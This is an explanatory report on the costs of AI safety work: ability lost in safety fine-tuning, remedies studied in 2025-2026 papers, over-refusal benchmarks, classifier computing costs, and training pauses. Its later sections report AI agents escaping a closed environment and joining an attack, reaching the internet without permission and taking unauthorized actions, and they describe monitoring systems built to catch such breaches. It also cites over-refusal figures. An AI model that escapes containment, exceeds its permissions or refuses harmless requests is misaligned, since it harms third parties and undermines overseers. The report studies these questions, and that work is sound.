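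These percentages show how often one answer was better, regardless of the margin. A figure of 57.9% is a mild preference, since 50% would mean no difference if there were no ties. Because the judge can declare ties, a figure below 50% does not prove that the safety-trained model won more often. The judge seems reliable enough. Three native speakers checked about 100 comparisons each in English, Korean and Chinese, and when neither they nor the judge called a tie, they agreed with the judge on the winner 88% to 93% of the time.

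Refusals explain only part of the loss in answer quality. On the hardest test set, differences in this loss largely matched differences in refusal rates. On the other two sets, the two versions refused almost equally often in most cases, yet one still gave better answers. When both answered, the judge usually preferred one answer because it had more practical detail or covered more of the question. Neither refusal counts nor exam scores would show this loss.

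In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages*, Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues (2026) studied Hausa, a West African language. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 3,000 human-corrected safety examples, either alone or with 7,000 raw machine translations added. They tested supervised fine-tuning both on its own and followed by direct preference optimisation (DPO). They scored helpfulness and fluency from 0 to 1.

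| Version | Harmless requests refused | Helpfulness | Fluency of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 9.6% | 0.256 | 0.021 |
| Fine-tuned, 3,000 examples | 40.5% | 0.180 | 0.238 |
| Fine-tuned, 10,000 examples | 24.5% | 0.260 | 0.350 |
| Fine-tuned and DPO, 3,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.255 | 0.023 |
| Fine-tuned and DPO, 10,000 examples | 11.0% | 0.235 | 0.036 |

Fine-tuning on the small dataset reduced helpfulness by 30% and quadrupled wrongful refusals. With the larger dataset, helpfulness returned to its original level, but the model still refused far more harmless requests than before fine-tuning. Even rough translations helped, perhaps because they gave the model more Hausa text to train on.

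The study doesn't show how much this improved safety, because all five versions scored 100% for refusing harmful requests. Even the model with no extra training did, though it could hardly write Hausa. In one published example, that model responds to a question about shoplifting with a muddled description of the shop. The judge counted such answers as safe.

Lemofouet and colleagues interpret the DPO results as a trade-off in which the model learns more precisely when to refuse but loses fluency. A simpler reading is that DPO undid most of the fine-tuning. All three measures in the table returned almost to their starting values, and in the published examples the DPO models' answers closely resemble the original model's, including a Chinese answer to the same Hausa question.

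### Small fine-tunes and developers' own training

Ten minutes of training on refusals alone is very different from how leading developers train their models. OpenAI mixed pretraining text into InstructGPT's training, and Anthropic trained on helpful and harmless conversations together. DeepSeek's report on its R1 reasoning model, which Huang and colleagues quote, describes a second stage of reinforcement learning meant to improve helpfulness and harmlessness while refining reasoning. Huang and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, and acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning. Their experiment better represents someone who downloads an open reasoning model and tries to make it safe on a small budget.

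The measurements from developers' own pipelines cover models of 52 and 175 billion parameters, but they date from 2022, before developers trained models to reason at length. Bai and colleagues warned against extrapolating from small models to large ones, since only the small ones lost ability in their tests. But the 32-billion-parameter models in the *Safety Tax* experiment lost a great deal of ability, so size alone does not protect a model from a poor choice of training data.

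Some newer work makes safety part of the main training. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) traces unsafe behavior to particular training examples. It reports results for four models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, trained on a filtered post-training dataset called SafeTulu. Attacks on these models succeeded less often than attacks on models trained on the unfiltered data, and general ability stayed about the same. This is a counterexample to the claim that safety training must reduce ability, though the models are small and filtering data is a different intervention from teaching refusals.

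The baseline runs in that study also show how noisy such comparisons can be. For the smallest Qwen model, removing training examples at random appeared to raise the score on an instruction-following test from 37.2 to 45.2. The uncertainty on the first figure was 7.4 points, so the removal may have had no effect.

Larger test sets would make a small alignment tax easier to detect. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026), which adds safety training before post-training, uses at most 300 questions from each test. With 300 questions and a score of 70%, the 95% confidence interval is about ±5 points, too wide to detect a small tax on a single test.

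The definition of the tax can also bias the result. *SAVeR²* (2026), which trains reasoning models for safety with automatically checkable rewards, counts any fall in reasoning performance as a tax and any rise as zero. Suppose safety training has no effect, but chance moves each score up or down with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average tax under this definition would be 2 points, because chance gains would not offset chance losses. Averaging the signed differences avoids this bias and allows for negative taxes.

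### Extra data and training time

Most of these experiments compare finished models, so they don't measure a sample-efficiency tax. InstructGPT provides the closest thing to a count of the extra data. Ouyang and colleagues ran 256,000 episodes of reinforcement learning, each consisting of one answer to one prompt, and used eight pretraining examples per episode to limit forgetting, or about two million extra examples in total. They chose that amount, and fewer examples might have worked as well. Even two million did not fully restore performance on translation or DROP.

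Training the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT with the pretraining mixture took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, 1.6% of the 3,640 used to train GPT-3. This is well below Leike's guess of 5% to 20%, but his figure is for development as a whole, including people's time. Ouyang and colleagues do not report how much of the 60 petaflop/s-days the pretraining examples added.

A 1.3-billion-parameter model trained for twice as many episodes as usual scored above GPT-3 on SQuAD and DROP at first but slightly below by the end, even though its training included pretraining text. The alignment tax on those tests therefore depended on when training stopped.

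The matched pair of 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models would be a good starting point for measuring learning speed directly. Researchers could test both models at regular intervals during training and count how many more examples the safety-trained one needs to reach the same score.

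## Experiments on the causes of the loss in language models and ways to reduce it

The fine-tuning in *Safety Tax* that halved a reasoning model's accuracy was an unusually crude way to teach refusal. Most of the newer methods described here reduce the original model's ability by less than 5%, at least in the tests their inventors chose. Researchers designed them around three suspected causes of the loss: safety examples written in a style unlike the model's own, training the model to imitate complete answers it would not have produced (off-policy training), and safety updates that change the weights in directions that other abilities depend on. If a method works, that is some evidence for the cause it targets, but it may work for a different reason.

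### Safety examples in an unfamiliar style

Developers often take safety examples from another, usually larger, model. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models*, the study that rewrote such examples to resemble the target model's own output, blames the mismatch in style for much of the damage. Its procedure has four steps:

1. The model that will receive the safety training restates each example's chain of thought in its own words.
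2. It does the same with the final answer.
3. A filter rejects any rewrite that runs past 5,000 tokens or comments on the rewriting task, and restores the original text.
4. The developer fine-tunes the model on the resulting examples in the usual way.

The researchers tried this on three datasets of about 1,000 examples each: the one-sentence DirectRefusal set; R1-ACT, in which the reasoning follows a fixed three-step assessment; and STAR-1, in which the reasoning is based on written safety policies. In the table, accuracy is the average score on four reasoning and knowledge tests, and safety is the share of safe answers on three sets of harmful prompts.

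| Model and data | Accuracy before | Original examples | Rewritten examples | Safety before | Original examples | Rewritten examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, DirectRefusal | 57.8% | 18.5% | 48.7% | 38.3% | 99.5% | 96.3% |
| 7B, R1-ACT | 57.8% | 21.1% | 42.3% | 38.3% | 98.4% | 98.4% |
| 7B, STAR-1 | 57.8% | 40.7% | 44.1% | 38.3% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| 32B, DirectRefusal | 68.4% | 47.0% | 60.1% | 27.6% | 97.0% | 93.9% |

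With DirectRefusal, rewriting cut the performance tax from 68% to 16% on the 7-billion-parameter model and from 31% to 12% on the larger one. It also reduced safety somewhat. On WildJailbreak, whose harmful requests are disguised, the larger model's share of safe answers fell from 91.6% to 82.0%.

The best evidence for the proposed cause comes from an experiment with 600 examples in which the researchers varied only the share they rewrote. Accuracy rose from 29.0% with no examples rewritten to 66.4% with all of them rewritten. But rewriting also turns DirectRefusal's one sentence into hundreds of different ones, so the benefit could come from variety rather than style. The small gain on STAR-1, whose reasoning was already more varied, fits that explanation.

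Accuracy fell as the model's maths answers drifted from the original model's, but this is weaker evidence, because a model that has lost the ability to reason will write different answers whatever caused the loss.

Using a lighter training method may matter as much as rewriting the training examples. QLoRA leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small set of added ones. With rewritten DirectRefusal data, it raised safety from 38.3% to 98.7%, while accuracy went from 57.8% to 59.2%. It isn't clear how much the rewriting contributed, because the comparison run on the original examples apparently had no effect. Its scores on all three safety tests were the same as the untrained model's.

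Over-refusal also rose sharply. On XSTest, a set of harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, the 7-billion-parameter model answered every question before safety training but only half after training on DirectRefusal. Training on just ten examples had almost the same effect.

### Imitating answers the model would not have written

An earlier method, ThinkSafe, avoids the mismatch in style by having the model write its own safety examples. Developers instruct the model to refuse, collect its refusals, and fine-tune it on them without the instruction. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this method is still flawed because the model would not have written these refusals without the instruction, and because fine-tuning gives every token equal weight although only a few decide whether the model refuses.

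To find those tokens, they took 500 answers to harmful prompts from a small Qwen3 model and compared its next-token probabilities with and without a safety instruction. The gap was largest within the first 10 tokens and shrank after about 30. It was especially large at openers such as "Sure" and "Here". They measured it with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares two sets of probabilities, p and q:

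D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x) / q(x))

Suppose only two words are possible at each position. If the instructed model gives "Sorry" a 90% probability as the opening word and the uninstructed model gives it 10%, the divergence is 1.76. At a later word where the probabilities are 60% and 55%, it is 0.005. Training that reduces the divergence therefore changes the probabilities for the opening word far more than those for the later word.

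Their method, OPSA, works as follows:

1. GPT-5.5 writes 30 candidate safety instructions, and the researchers keep the one that most often turns the model's unsafe answers into safe ones.
2. The model in training, called the student, answers a prompt without seeing the instruction.
3. A frozen copy of the original model, called the teacher, reads the same prompt and answer together with the instruction. For harmless prompts, a different instruction tells it to help. The teacher gives its own probabilities for each next token.
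4. The algorithm adjusts the student to reduce the divergence at every token, then repeats the process with fresh answers.

Fu and colleagues tested five reasoning models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. These averages come from their scores:

| Training | Harmful answers | Harmless requests refused | Maths, science and coding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.1% | 0.7% | 68.3% |
| SafeChain (examples from a larger model) | 41.3% | 1.6% | 63.8% |
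| ThinkSafe | 17.2% | 9.9% | 64.8% |
| OPSA | 12.5% | 7.0% | 67.9% |

The average performance tax was 5% with ThinkSafe and 0.6% with OPSA. More than half of OPSA's lead in ability came from HumanEval, a coding test with only 164 problems. Without it, the lead would shrink from 3.0 points to 1.6. For the smallest model, Fu and colleagues also reported the training checkpoint that scored best on the safety tests themselves, which favours a checkpoint that scored well by chance.

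The comparison doesn't isolate off-policy training as the cause, because OPSA changes two things. The student learns from its own current answers, and its target is the teacher's full set of probabilities instead of a single correct token. Training on the teacher's probabilities over fixed texts would separate the two effects.

The choice of instruction matters too. In smaller runs on the 0.6-billion-parameter model, replacing a weak instruction with the strongest one reduced harmful answers from 73% to 5% on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful prompts. Fu and colleagues' figures for one set of harmless prompts show refusals rising from 0.3% to 23.5%, although they write that stronger instructions did not increase over-refusal.

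OPSA was especially effective against attacks that force the first words of the answer, where the analysis had found the largest gap. These attacks never succeeded on two of the five models. OPSA did worse than ThinkSafe on three of the five models against PAIR, an attack in which another model keeps revising the prompt.

### Updates that disturb other abilities

A training update moves a model's weights in some direction, and a direction that makes the model safer may also make it worse at something else. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* uses orthogonal gradient projection to remove the part of the safety update that affects selected abilities.

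Take a model with two weights, x and y. Suppose its ability rises fastest in the direction u = (1, 0), and the safety update is s = (−3, 4). The projection is:

projected update = s − (s · u)u

Here s · u is −3, so the projection adds 3 to the first coordinate, giving (0, 4). The update's length falls from 5 to 4, which is 80% of the original.

Projection protects ability only to first order, because it accounts for the slope of the ability score at the current weights but not its curvature. Suppose ability equals x − y²/2, both weights start at zero, and the full update is (−3, 4). A tenth of this update lowers ability by 0.38 without projection and by 0.08 with it, so projection avoids 79% of the loss. Taking the full update in one step lowers ability by 11 without projection and by 8 with it, so projection avoids only 27%. The slope also changes as the weights move. At (0, 4), where the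 projected update ends, the slope is (1, −4), so protecting only the original direction (1, 0) is no longer enough.

The method therefore takes small steps and measures the slope again at intervals:

1. It computes the gradient, or direction of steepest change, on up to 200 examples each of helpfulness and truthfulness.
2. It makes these two directions perpendicular, so that it can remove each one separately.
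3. It computes the safety update on a batch of safety examples.
4. It subtracts the parts that lie along the two protected directions, then updates the weights.
5. It measures the protected directions again every 5 steps in direct preference optimisation (DPO) or every 30 in supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model with fine-tuning followed by DPO. Higher scores are better on every test:

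| Test | Before | Ordinary training | With projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| StrongReject (safety) | 44.8 | 95.5 | 97.1 |
| WildChat (safety) | 16.0 | 65.8 | 63.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.3 | 51.9 | 64.0 |
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 3.3 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| AdvGLUE (altered language tasks) | 77.6 | 66.9 | 72.4 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 73.5 | 72.1 | 70.6 |

Over all six ability tests, including two not shown, the tax fell from 9% to 3%. The paper's summary figure, an average gain, rises from 34.0% to 42.7%. This figure is less informative because it averages percentage changes over both safety and ability tests, and about six-sevenths of the rise comes from SimpleQA, where the original model answered only 3.3% of questions correctly.

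Experiments that protected one direction at a time give stronger evidence for the proposed cause. DPO alone lowered the SimpleQA score from 3.3% to 1.6%. Protecting only the helpfulness direction raised it to 1.9%, while protecting only the truthfulness direction raised it to 3.2%. If projection merely weakened the safety update, the choice of direction should not have mattered so much.

In supervised fine-tuning, projection added 61% to the training time. Mixing in 10,000 general examples, the usual remedy for forgetting, added 125%.

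Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, use a different projection. Their method, NSPO, protects the outputs of each layer of the network:

1. Feed 1,000 general examples of common-sense, maths and coding tasks to the original model, and record the inputs K to each layer.
2. Find the directions in which those inputs have almost no component. These make up the null space.
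3. Have the model write several answers to each harmful prompt. Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier, scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the safer ones more likely.
4. Before each update, remove any part of the weight change that would act on the recorded inputs.

A linear layer with weights W turns the inputs K into WK. If a weight change Δ satisfies ΔK = 0, then:

(W + Δ)K = WK

In the two-weight example, suppose every recorded input is a multiple of (1, 0). The original change (−3, 4) alters the output for the input (1, 0) by −3, while the projected change (0, 4) leaves it the same. In a linear layer, the output stays exactly the same however large the projected change is, which is a stronger guarantee than a first-order one. But the guarantee covers only the recorded inputs, and in practice the method treats very small components as zero. Recording more examples preserved more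 ability but left less room for safety training, and safety scores fell.

With NSPO, the share of HarmBench prompts that drew a harmful answer fell from 13.8% to 0.5% on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 and from 7.5% to 0.2% on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The average tax over seven ability tests was −0.4% for Qwen and 1.3% for Llama. Each training step took 5% to 8% longer than in the same reinforcement learning without projection. None of the seven tests consists of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so over-refusal could have risen unnoticed.

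### Fewer examples, more training data or an earlier start

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, combine on-policy training with a much narrower target. They find a direction in the model's internal activity that separates harmful from harmless prompts, and add it to the activity of a copy of the model so that the copy refuses everything. They then pick the 50 tokens most strongly linked to refusal. The model being trained answers 100 harmful prompts and learns to match the copy's probabilities on those tokens only. Finding the direction takes another 320 prompts.

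On the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, the average attack success rate over seven safety tests fell from 4.6% to 1.5%, and average ability rose slightly. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, the attack success rate fell only from 3.8% to 3.5%, with a tax of 0.7%. Both models were already safe on most prompts, so training changed little. Matching the copy on the whole vocabulary instead of 50 tokens lowered maths and coding scores on all four models that Li and colleagues tested.

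*SAVeR²* uses projection only when the safety and reasoning updates conflict. If reasoning ability rises in the direction (1, 0), a safety update of (−3, 4) becomes (0, 4), but an update of (3, 4) is unchanged because it helps both safety and reasoning. Orthogonal gradient projection would reduce both updates to (0, 4).

The method also trains on maths, coding and general problems alongside the safety data. On a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, average safety rose from 44.0% to 92.8%, and ability fell from 65.5% to 64.8%. The original model was not trained on the extra problems, so the comparison probably understates the alignment tax. Removing the projection lowered one maths score only from 93.1% to 90.6% and one coding score from 33.7% to 32.5%, which suggests that the extra problems do much to preserve the model's ability.

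The version with the matching safety scores also had severe over-refusal. It refused 47.7% of harmless requests on three tests, compared with 4.7% for the original model. Extra training on harmless prompts reduced this to 22.3% but also slightly lowered safety.

*Alignment Pretraining* moves part of alignment training into pretraining. The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and added synthetic documents about AI systems that behave well, which made up about 1% of the text. They then asked the models to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios, such as whether to avoid being shut down. Before post-training, the models chose the misaligned action 9% of the time with the documents and 45% without. After identical post-training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, they chose it 9% of the time with the documents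 and 34% without.

The added documents lowered the average score on seven ability tests from 49% to 45%, a tax of 9% when calculated from the unrounded scores. Adding them only in the last 1% of training reduced the tax to 4%. The researchers trained each version only once, so chance may explain part of either figure. A full run took about 20,000 processor-hours, but the late version needed only a billion extra tokens, and a developer could train an existing model on those.

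The same study tested filtering out text about AI, which affected 9.3% of the pretraining data. Filtering reduced misaligned choices from 45% to 31% and lowered ability by about 3%. Adding good examples worked better and required no filter.

Developers can also filter out hazardous technical material, and *Alignment Pretraining* cites earlier work in which this left models ignorant of the targeted topics. The 3% tax is a poor estimate of how much useful knowledge such filtering would remove. A filter for dangerous biology, for example, might remove facts that medical researchers need, yet scores on a general exam would barely drop.

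### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | Largest model | Ability tests | Remaining tax | Extra data or computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting examples | 32B | Four, on maths and science | 12% (16% to 27% at 7B) | One rewrite of about 1,000 examples |
| OPSA | 8B | Five, on maths, science and coding | 0.6% on average | Fresh answers and teacher probabilities throughout training |
| Orthogonal gradient projection | 8B | Six, on knowledge, instructions and language | About 3% | 61% more time in fine-tuning |
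| NSPO | 8B | Seven, including maths and coding | −0.4% to 1.3% | 1,000 general examples, 5% to 8% more time per step |
| SafeSteer | 8B | Five, including maths and coding | −0.4% to 1.2% | 420 prompts in total |
| *SAVeR²* | 671B | MMLU | 1.5% | 15,000 examples on 1,024 processors |
| Alignment pretraining | 6.9B | Seven, including knowledge and maths | 4% to 9% | 0.5 to 5.5 billion synthetic tokens |

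Readers can't rank the remedies by comparing the rows, because the teams tested ability in very different ways. The same 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 74.8% on a maths test in the NSPO study, but on a 500-question version of that test it scored 24.8% in the SafeSteer study and 19.2% in the study on rewriting. Such large differences must come mainly from the test set-up, such as the prompt, the length limit or the way the grader reads an answer.

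Only one of these methods has results on a model with more than 32 billion parameters. *SAVeR²* applied its training to the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 and raised the model's score for recognising risks in its reasoning from 38.0% to 73.0%, while its MMLU score fell from 86.6% to 85.3%. MMLU mostly tests knowledge, so this result is weak evidence of whether R1 kept its ability to solve long maths and coding problems. The result is also limited to a model from early 2025.

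Authors' choices of baseline probably do flatter their own methods. Niu and colleagues and Li and colleagues both tested the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on HarmBench, and both included W-DOOR and BFPO, two earlier methods that balance safety against ability. Here are the shares of attacks that succeeded:

| Training | NSPO study | SafeSteer study |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8% | 5.0% |
| W-DOOR | 0.5% | 14.5% |
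| BFPO | 11.3% | 4.5% |
| NSPO | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| SafeSteer | not tested | 0.5% |

NSPO nearly eliminated harmful answers when its inventors ran it, but had no effect on the same test when a rival team did. Across all seven safety tests, it improved only one of the rival team's four models. The teams used different judges, which could explain why their starting points differed but is unlikely to explain why the improvement disappeared. Either NSPO is sensitive to its settings or the rival team's run did not train properly.

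W-DOOR's results vary just as widely, since it nearly eliminated harmful answers in one study and almost tripled them in the other. A method may therefore beat a rival in one of these papers because the researchers knew better how to tune it. The change in a single model before and after training doesn't depend on how well they ran the rival methods, but other teams have not yet consistently reproduced even that change for NSPO.

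## Records of deployed systems: refusals, computing costs and delays

The experiments so far measured how safety training affects a model's test scores. A company with customers also pays to run safeguards around the model, refuses some harmless requests, and sometimes delays its own work. The published figures vary widely. A screen for dangerous questions that Anthropic tested in December 2025 refused one request in 2,000 and probably added about 1% to the computing. OpenAI's monitoring of its research models adds roughly 20% to the computing it covers. Both companies also delayed training twice in 2026, in one case for at least six weeks.

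The companies chose which of these figures to publish. Nobody sells ChatGPT or Anthropic's Claude without safeguards, so there is no baseline against which to compare either product as a whole. The most useful figures concern safeguards that a company can switch on and off separately, such as a filter on incoming requests. Safety training is part of the model itself, so customers never see how the model would behave without it.

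### How researchers test for over-refusal

Researchers wrote the harmless prompts in *XSTest* (2023) by hand, using words that sound dangerous. For example, a programmer who asks how to "kill a process" only wants to stop a program. *CourtGuard* (2026) explains that XSTest pairs such prompts with unsafe ones, so a model has to judge the intent instead of reacting to a word. Without the unsafe prompts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score. *Refusal Tokens* (2024) reports 250 safe prompts in ten categories and 200 unsafe prompts.

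With 250 safe prompts, one refusal changes the refusal rate by 0.4 percentage points, and a measured rate of 5% has a 95% confidence interval of about ±2.7 points. That is precise enough to detect the large rise in refusals that DirectRefusal caused, but not to rank two well-tuned products.

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) offers a larger test, with 580 prompts of 12 types, and marks the words in each prompt that might trigger a refusal. It also includes multi-turn conversations, where a model can go wrong by ignoring the context, and counts partial refusals separately from full ones.

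Refusal rates on these tests greatly overstate what ordinary customers experience, because researchers chose harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. If a model refuses 10% of such prompts, and one in 200 real requests is of this kind, then wrong refusals of such requests make up 0.05% of all real requests.

Some over-refusal comes from the training method and is avoidable. In *Refusal Tokens*, the model learns to produce a special token before each refusal. With a separate token for each category of refusal, the model refused over 5% fewer of XSTest's safe prompts and about 0.5% fewer of the unsafe ones. If these are percentage points, the model answered at least a dozen more safe prompts and about one more unsafe one.

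### Screens on requests and answers

Anthropic has published figures for several generations of its classifiers, which are separate models that read a conversation and stop it if the user appears to want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that the first version increased the computing needed to answer by 23.7%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. This is a net increase of 19 refused conversations, a small enough number that the true figure could easily be 0.2 or 0.5 points.

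Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, compared that design with three newer ones:

- **Last generation.** One classifier reads the request, and a smaller one reads the answer on its own.
- **Exchange classifier.** A single classifier reads the answer together with the request.
- **Two-stage cascade.** A small classifier reads everything and passes about 10% of exchanges to a larger one.
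- **Production system.** A probe, which is a very simple calculation on Claude's own internal activity, checks everything and passes about 5.5% to a separate classifier.

| System | Computing relative to last generation | Estimated addition to the model's computing | Live requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 100% | 23.7% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 36% | 0.038% |
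| Two-stage cascade | 27.8% | 6.6% | 0.036% |
| Production system | 3.5% | 0.8% | 0.050% |

Cunningham and colleagues report computing use only relative to the previous generation of classifiers. The third column assumes that the previous generation still added 23.7%. This is a rough guess because Anthropic has since changed both the classifiers and the models they protect.

The probe needs little computation because it reads internal activity that Claude has already computed. For Gemma 3, an open model with 27 billion parameters, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many. Almost all of the production system's computation therefore comes from the 5.5% of traffic that reaches the separate classifier.

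The fall in refusals is less impressive than the fall in computing. Cunningham and colleagues compare the production system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% from 2025, a drop of 87%. But their version of the last-generation system refused only 0.073% of live requests, and the drop from that figure is 32%. The production system also refused more requests than the two-stage cascade did.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. It includes requests that deserved a refusal, so the rate of wrongful refusals must be lower, but it leaves out requests that Claude itself declined. It is also an average over all customers. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did, so the screen probably flags a biologist far more often than someone asking for recipes.

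### Refusals and computing in the same unit

To compare two screens that differ in both respects, a developer has to put a price on a lost answer. For N requests, the cost of a screen is:

cost = N × (s × c + f × v)

Here c is the computing cost of one answer, s is the share that the screen adds to it, f is the share of requests that the screen wrongly refuses, and v is the value of a lost answer. Suppose c is $0.01, s is 5% and f is 0.5%. For a million requests, the screen adds $500 in computing costs and wrongly refuses 5,000 requests.

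| Value of a lost answer | Extra computing | Lost answers | Total per million requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0.01 | $500 | $50 | $550 |
| $0.10 | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
| $1 | $500 | $5,000 | $5,500 |
| $10 | $500 | $50,000 | $50,500 |

Wrongful refusals and computing cost the same when a lost answer is worth $0.10, ten times what an answer costs to compute. Above that value, wrongful refusals cost more. The actual loss varies widely. Someone who rewords the question and gets an answer loses a few seconds, but a refusal in the middle of a long automated job could waste a day.

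At $1 per lost answer, and counting every refusal as wrongful, the estimates for Anthropic's systems come to about $3,100 per million requests for the last generation, $1,020 for the two-stage cascade and $580 for the production system. The order of the last two depends on the value chosen. If a lost answer is worth more than about $4, the two-stage cascade is cheaper, because it refuses 140 fewer requests per million. (This ignores how well each system stops harmful requests, and the production system did better on that too.)

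### Monitoring a model's reasoning and actions

Safeguards also use computing power before a model reaches customers. In July 2026, during internal testing, OpenAI's agents broke out of a closed environment and took part in an attack on Hugging Face, another AI company. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes the monitoring the company introduced afterwards.

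The design resembles Anthropic's cascade. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages staff, who are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI requires this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which a model at or above the level of its Sol model uses tools. For Astra, a more capable model, the monitoring covers every use of tools.

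OpenAI puts the overhead at roughly 20% of the inference computing that it monitors, with large differences between workloads. The estimate for Anthropic's screen is far lower, at 0.8%, but that screen looks for a few weapons topics in one conversation, while OpenAI's investigators have to work out what an agent did over a long series of actions.

The 20% also applies only to monitored work, so if monitored inference makes up half of a project's computing, the total rises by 10%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI won't pass the cost directly to customers.

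OpenAI's figure covers running the monitors but not keeping a model's reasoning readable, which would be a separate tax. A model that writes out each step in plain words may need more tokens than one that reasons in private shorthand or without writing anything down. If readable reasoning took 10% more tokens, for instance, and monitoring added 20% to that, the total would rise by 32%.

### Money and staff

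OpenAI wrote that securing its research environments had caused "great cost and delays" but gave no dollar figure. Outside experts told Fortune (2026) that they estimated the computing OpenAI used to investigate the July attack cost $4 million to $15 million.

This money may not belong in the alignment tax. OpenAI spent it because its safeguards had failed, and a company with weaker safeguards might have had a larger bill. If stronger isolation had prevented the attack, the savings would offset part of the cost of the isolation. A full account would subtract the expected cost of accidents from the cost of preventing them, and the resulting tax could sometimes be negative.

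The staff figures are second-hand. *Anthropic pushes next model's pre-training from November to January* (2026), from the news aggregator AiSeek, cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), from the Beijing newspaper 北京商报, had reported in September that Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to safety and reliability teams. The two groups may overlap.

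Both numbers give a sense of scale, though neither is a share of Anthropic's workforce. If an engineer costs the company $500,000 a year, 100 engineers cost $50 million a year, more than three times the highest estimate for OpenAI's investigation. The company also loses whatever those people would have built otherwise, which may be worth more than their pay.

### Delays and pauses in 2026

The time-to-deployment tax, the last of Leike's three, used to be a matter of guesswork. In 2026 both companies gave dates.

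| Company | Work held back | When | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | From late July | Two weeks |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Summer | Still on hold on 18 August |
| Anthropic | Some reinforcement learning | Reported on 1 September | Temporary |
| OpenAI | Training of its most advanced models | After an incident on 20 September | Until 1 October |
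| Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | From November | At least six weeks |

A pause in training doesn't necessarily delay a release by the same amount. *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk* (Constantin, 2026) reported that on 7 August OpenAI said it was slowing work on Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. OpenAI began releasing the model about four weeks later, according to Fortune (2026). Without the slowdown, Astra might have come out in August, or on the same day it actually did.

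Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the two-week pause would affect later releases but that a new model was still due soon. 刘 (Liu, 2026) reported this in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The article also reported that some online commenters were suspicious, pointing out that a company could call a pause a safety measure when the training run was simply going badly, and that outsiders would struggle to tell the difference. OpenAI's accounts of the incidents make that unlikely to explain the whole pause, but they don't show how much of the two weeks the safety work needed.

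The September pause followed a smaller incident, in which an agent under test reached the internet without permission. OpenAI had tightened its controls a month earlier, and Kahn (2026) concluded in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that those measures were insufficient. OpenAI announced the pause on 25 September. Training resumed on 1 October with internet access barred, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), so the pause lasted between 6 and 11 days.

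The delay is only part of what OpenAI lost in that pause. According to 北京商报, OpenAI will not resume the affected training run and will start a new one with more alignment training. Most of the computing used for the old run is therefore lost. Stricter isolation will also make later work slower or more expensive. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes an offline setting for training and evaluation that the company had to build and then test with its strongest models.

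OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how the company suspended internal access to a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that existing evaluations hadn't covered. Staff used the failures to write new evaluations and improve the monitoring, then restored limited access. OpenAI can reuse that work for later models, so counting the whole delay against one model would overstate its alignment tax.

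Anthropic's first pause also followed an incident. Mills and Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, note that the company had previously said it wouldn't need to pause if its guardrails were followed. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a second delay. Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Amodei said no incident had prompted the decision.

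News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had delayed. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general releases, while *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training. Amodei's statement, quoted at length in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), refers to pretraining. Anthropic could still make up some of the six weeks during post-training, or lose more time.

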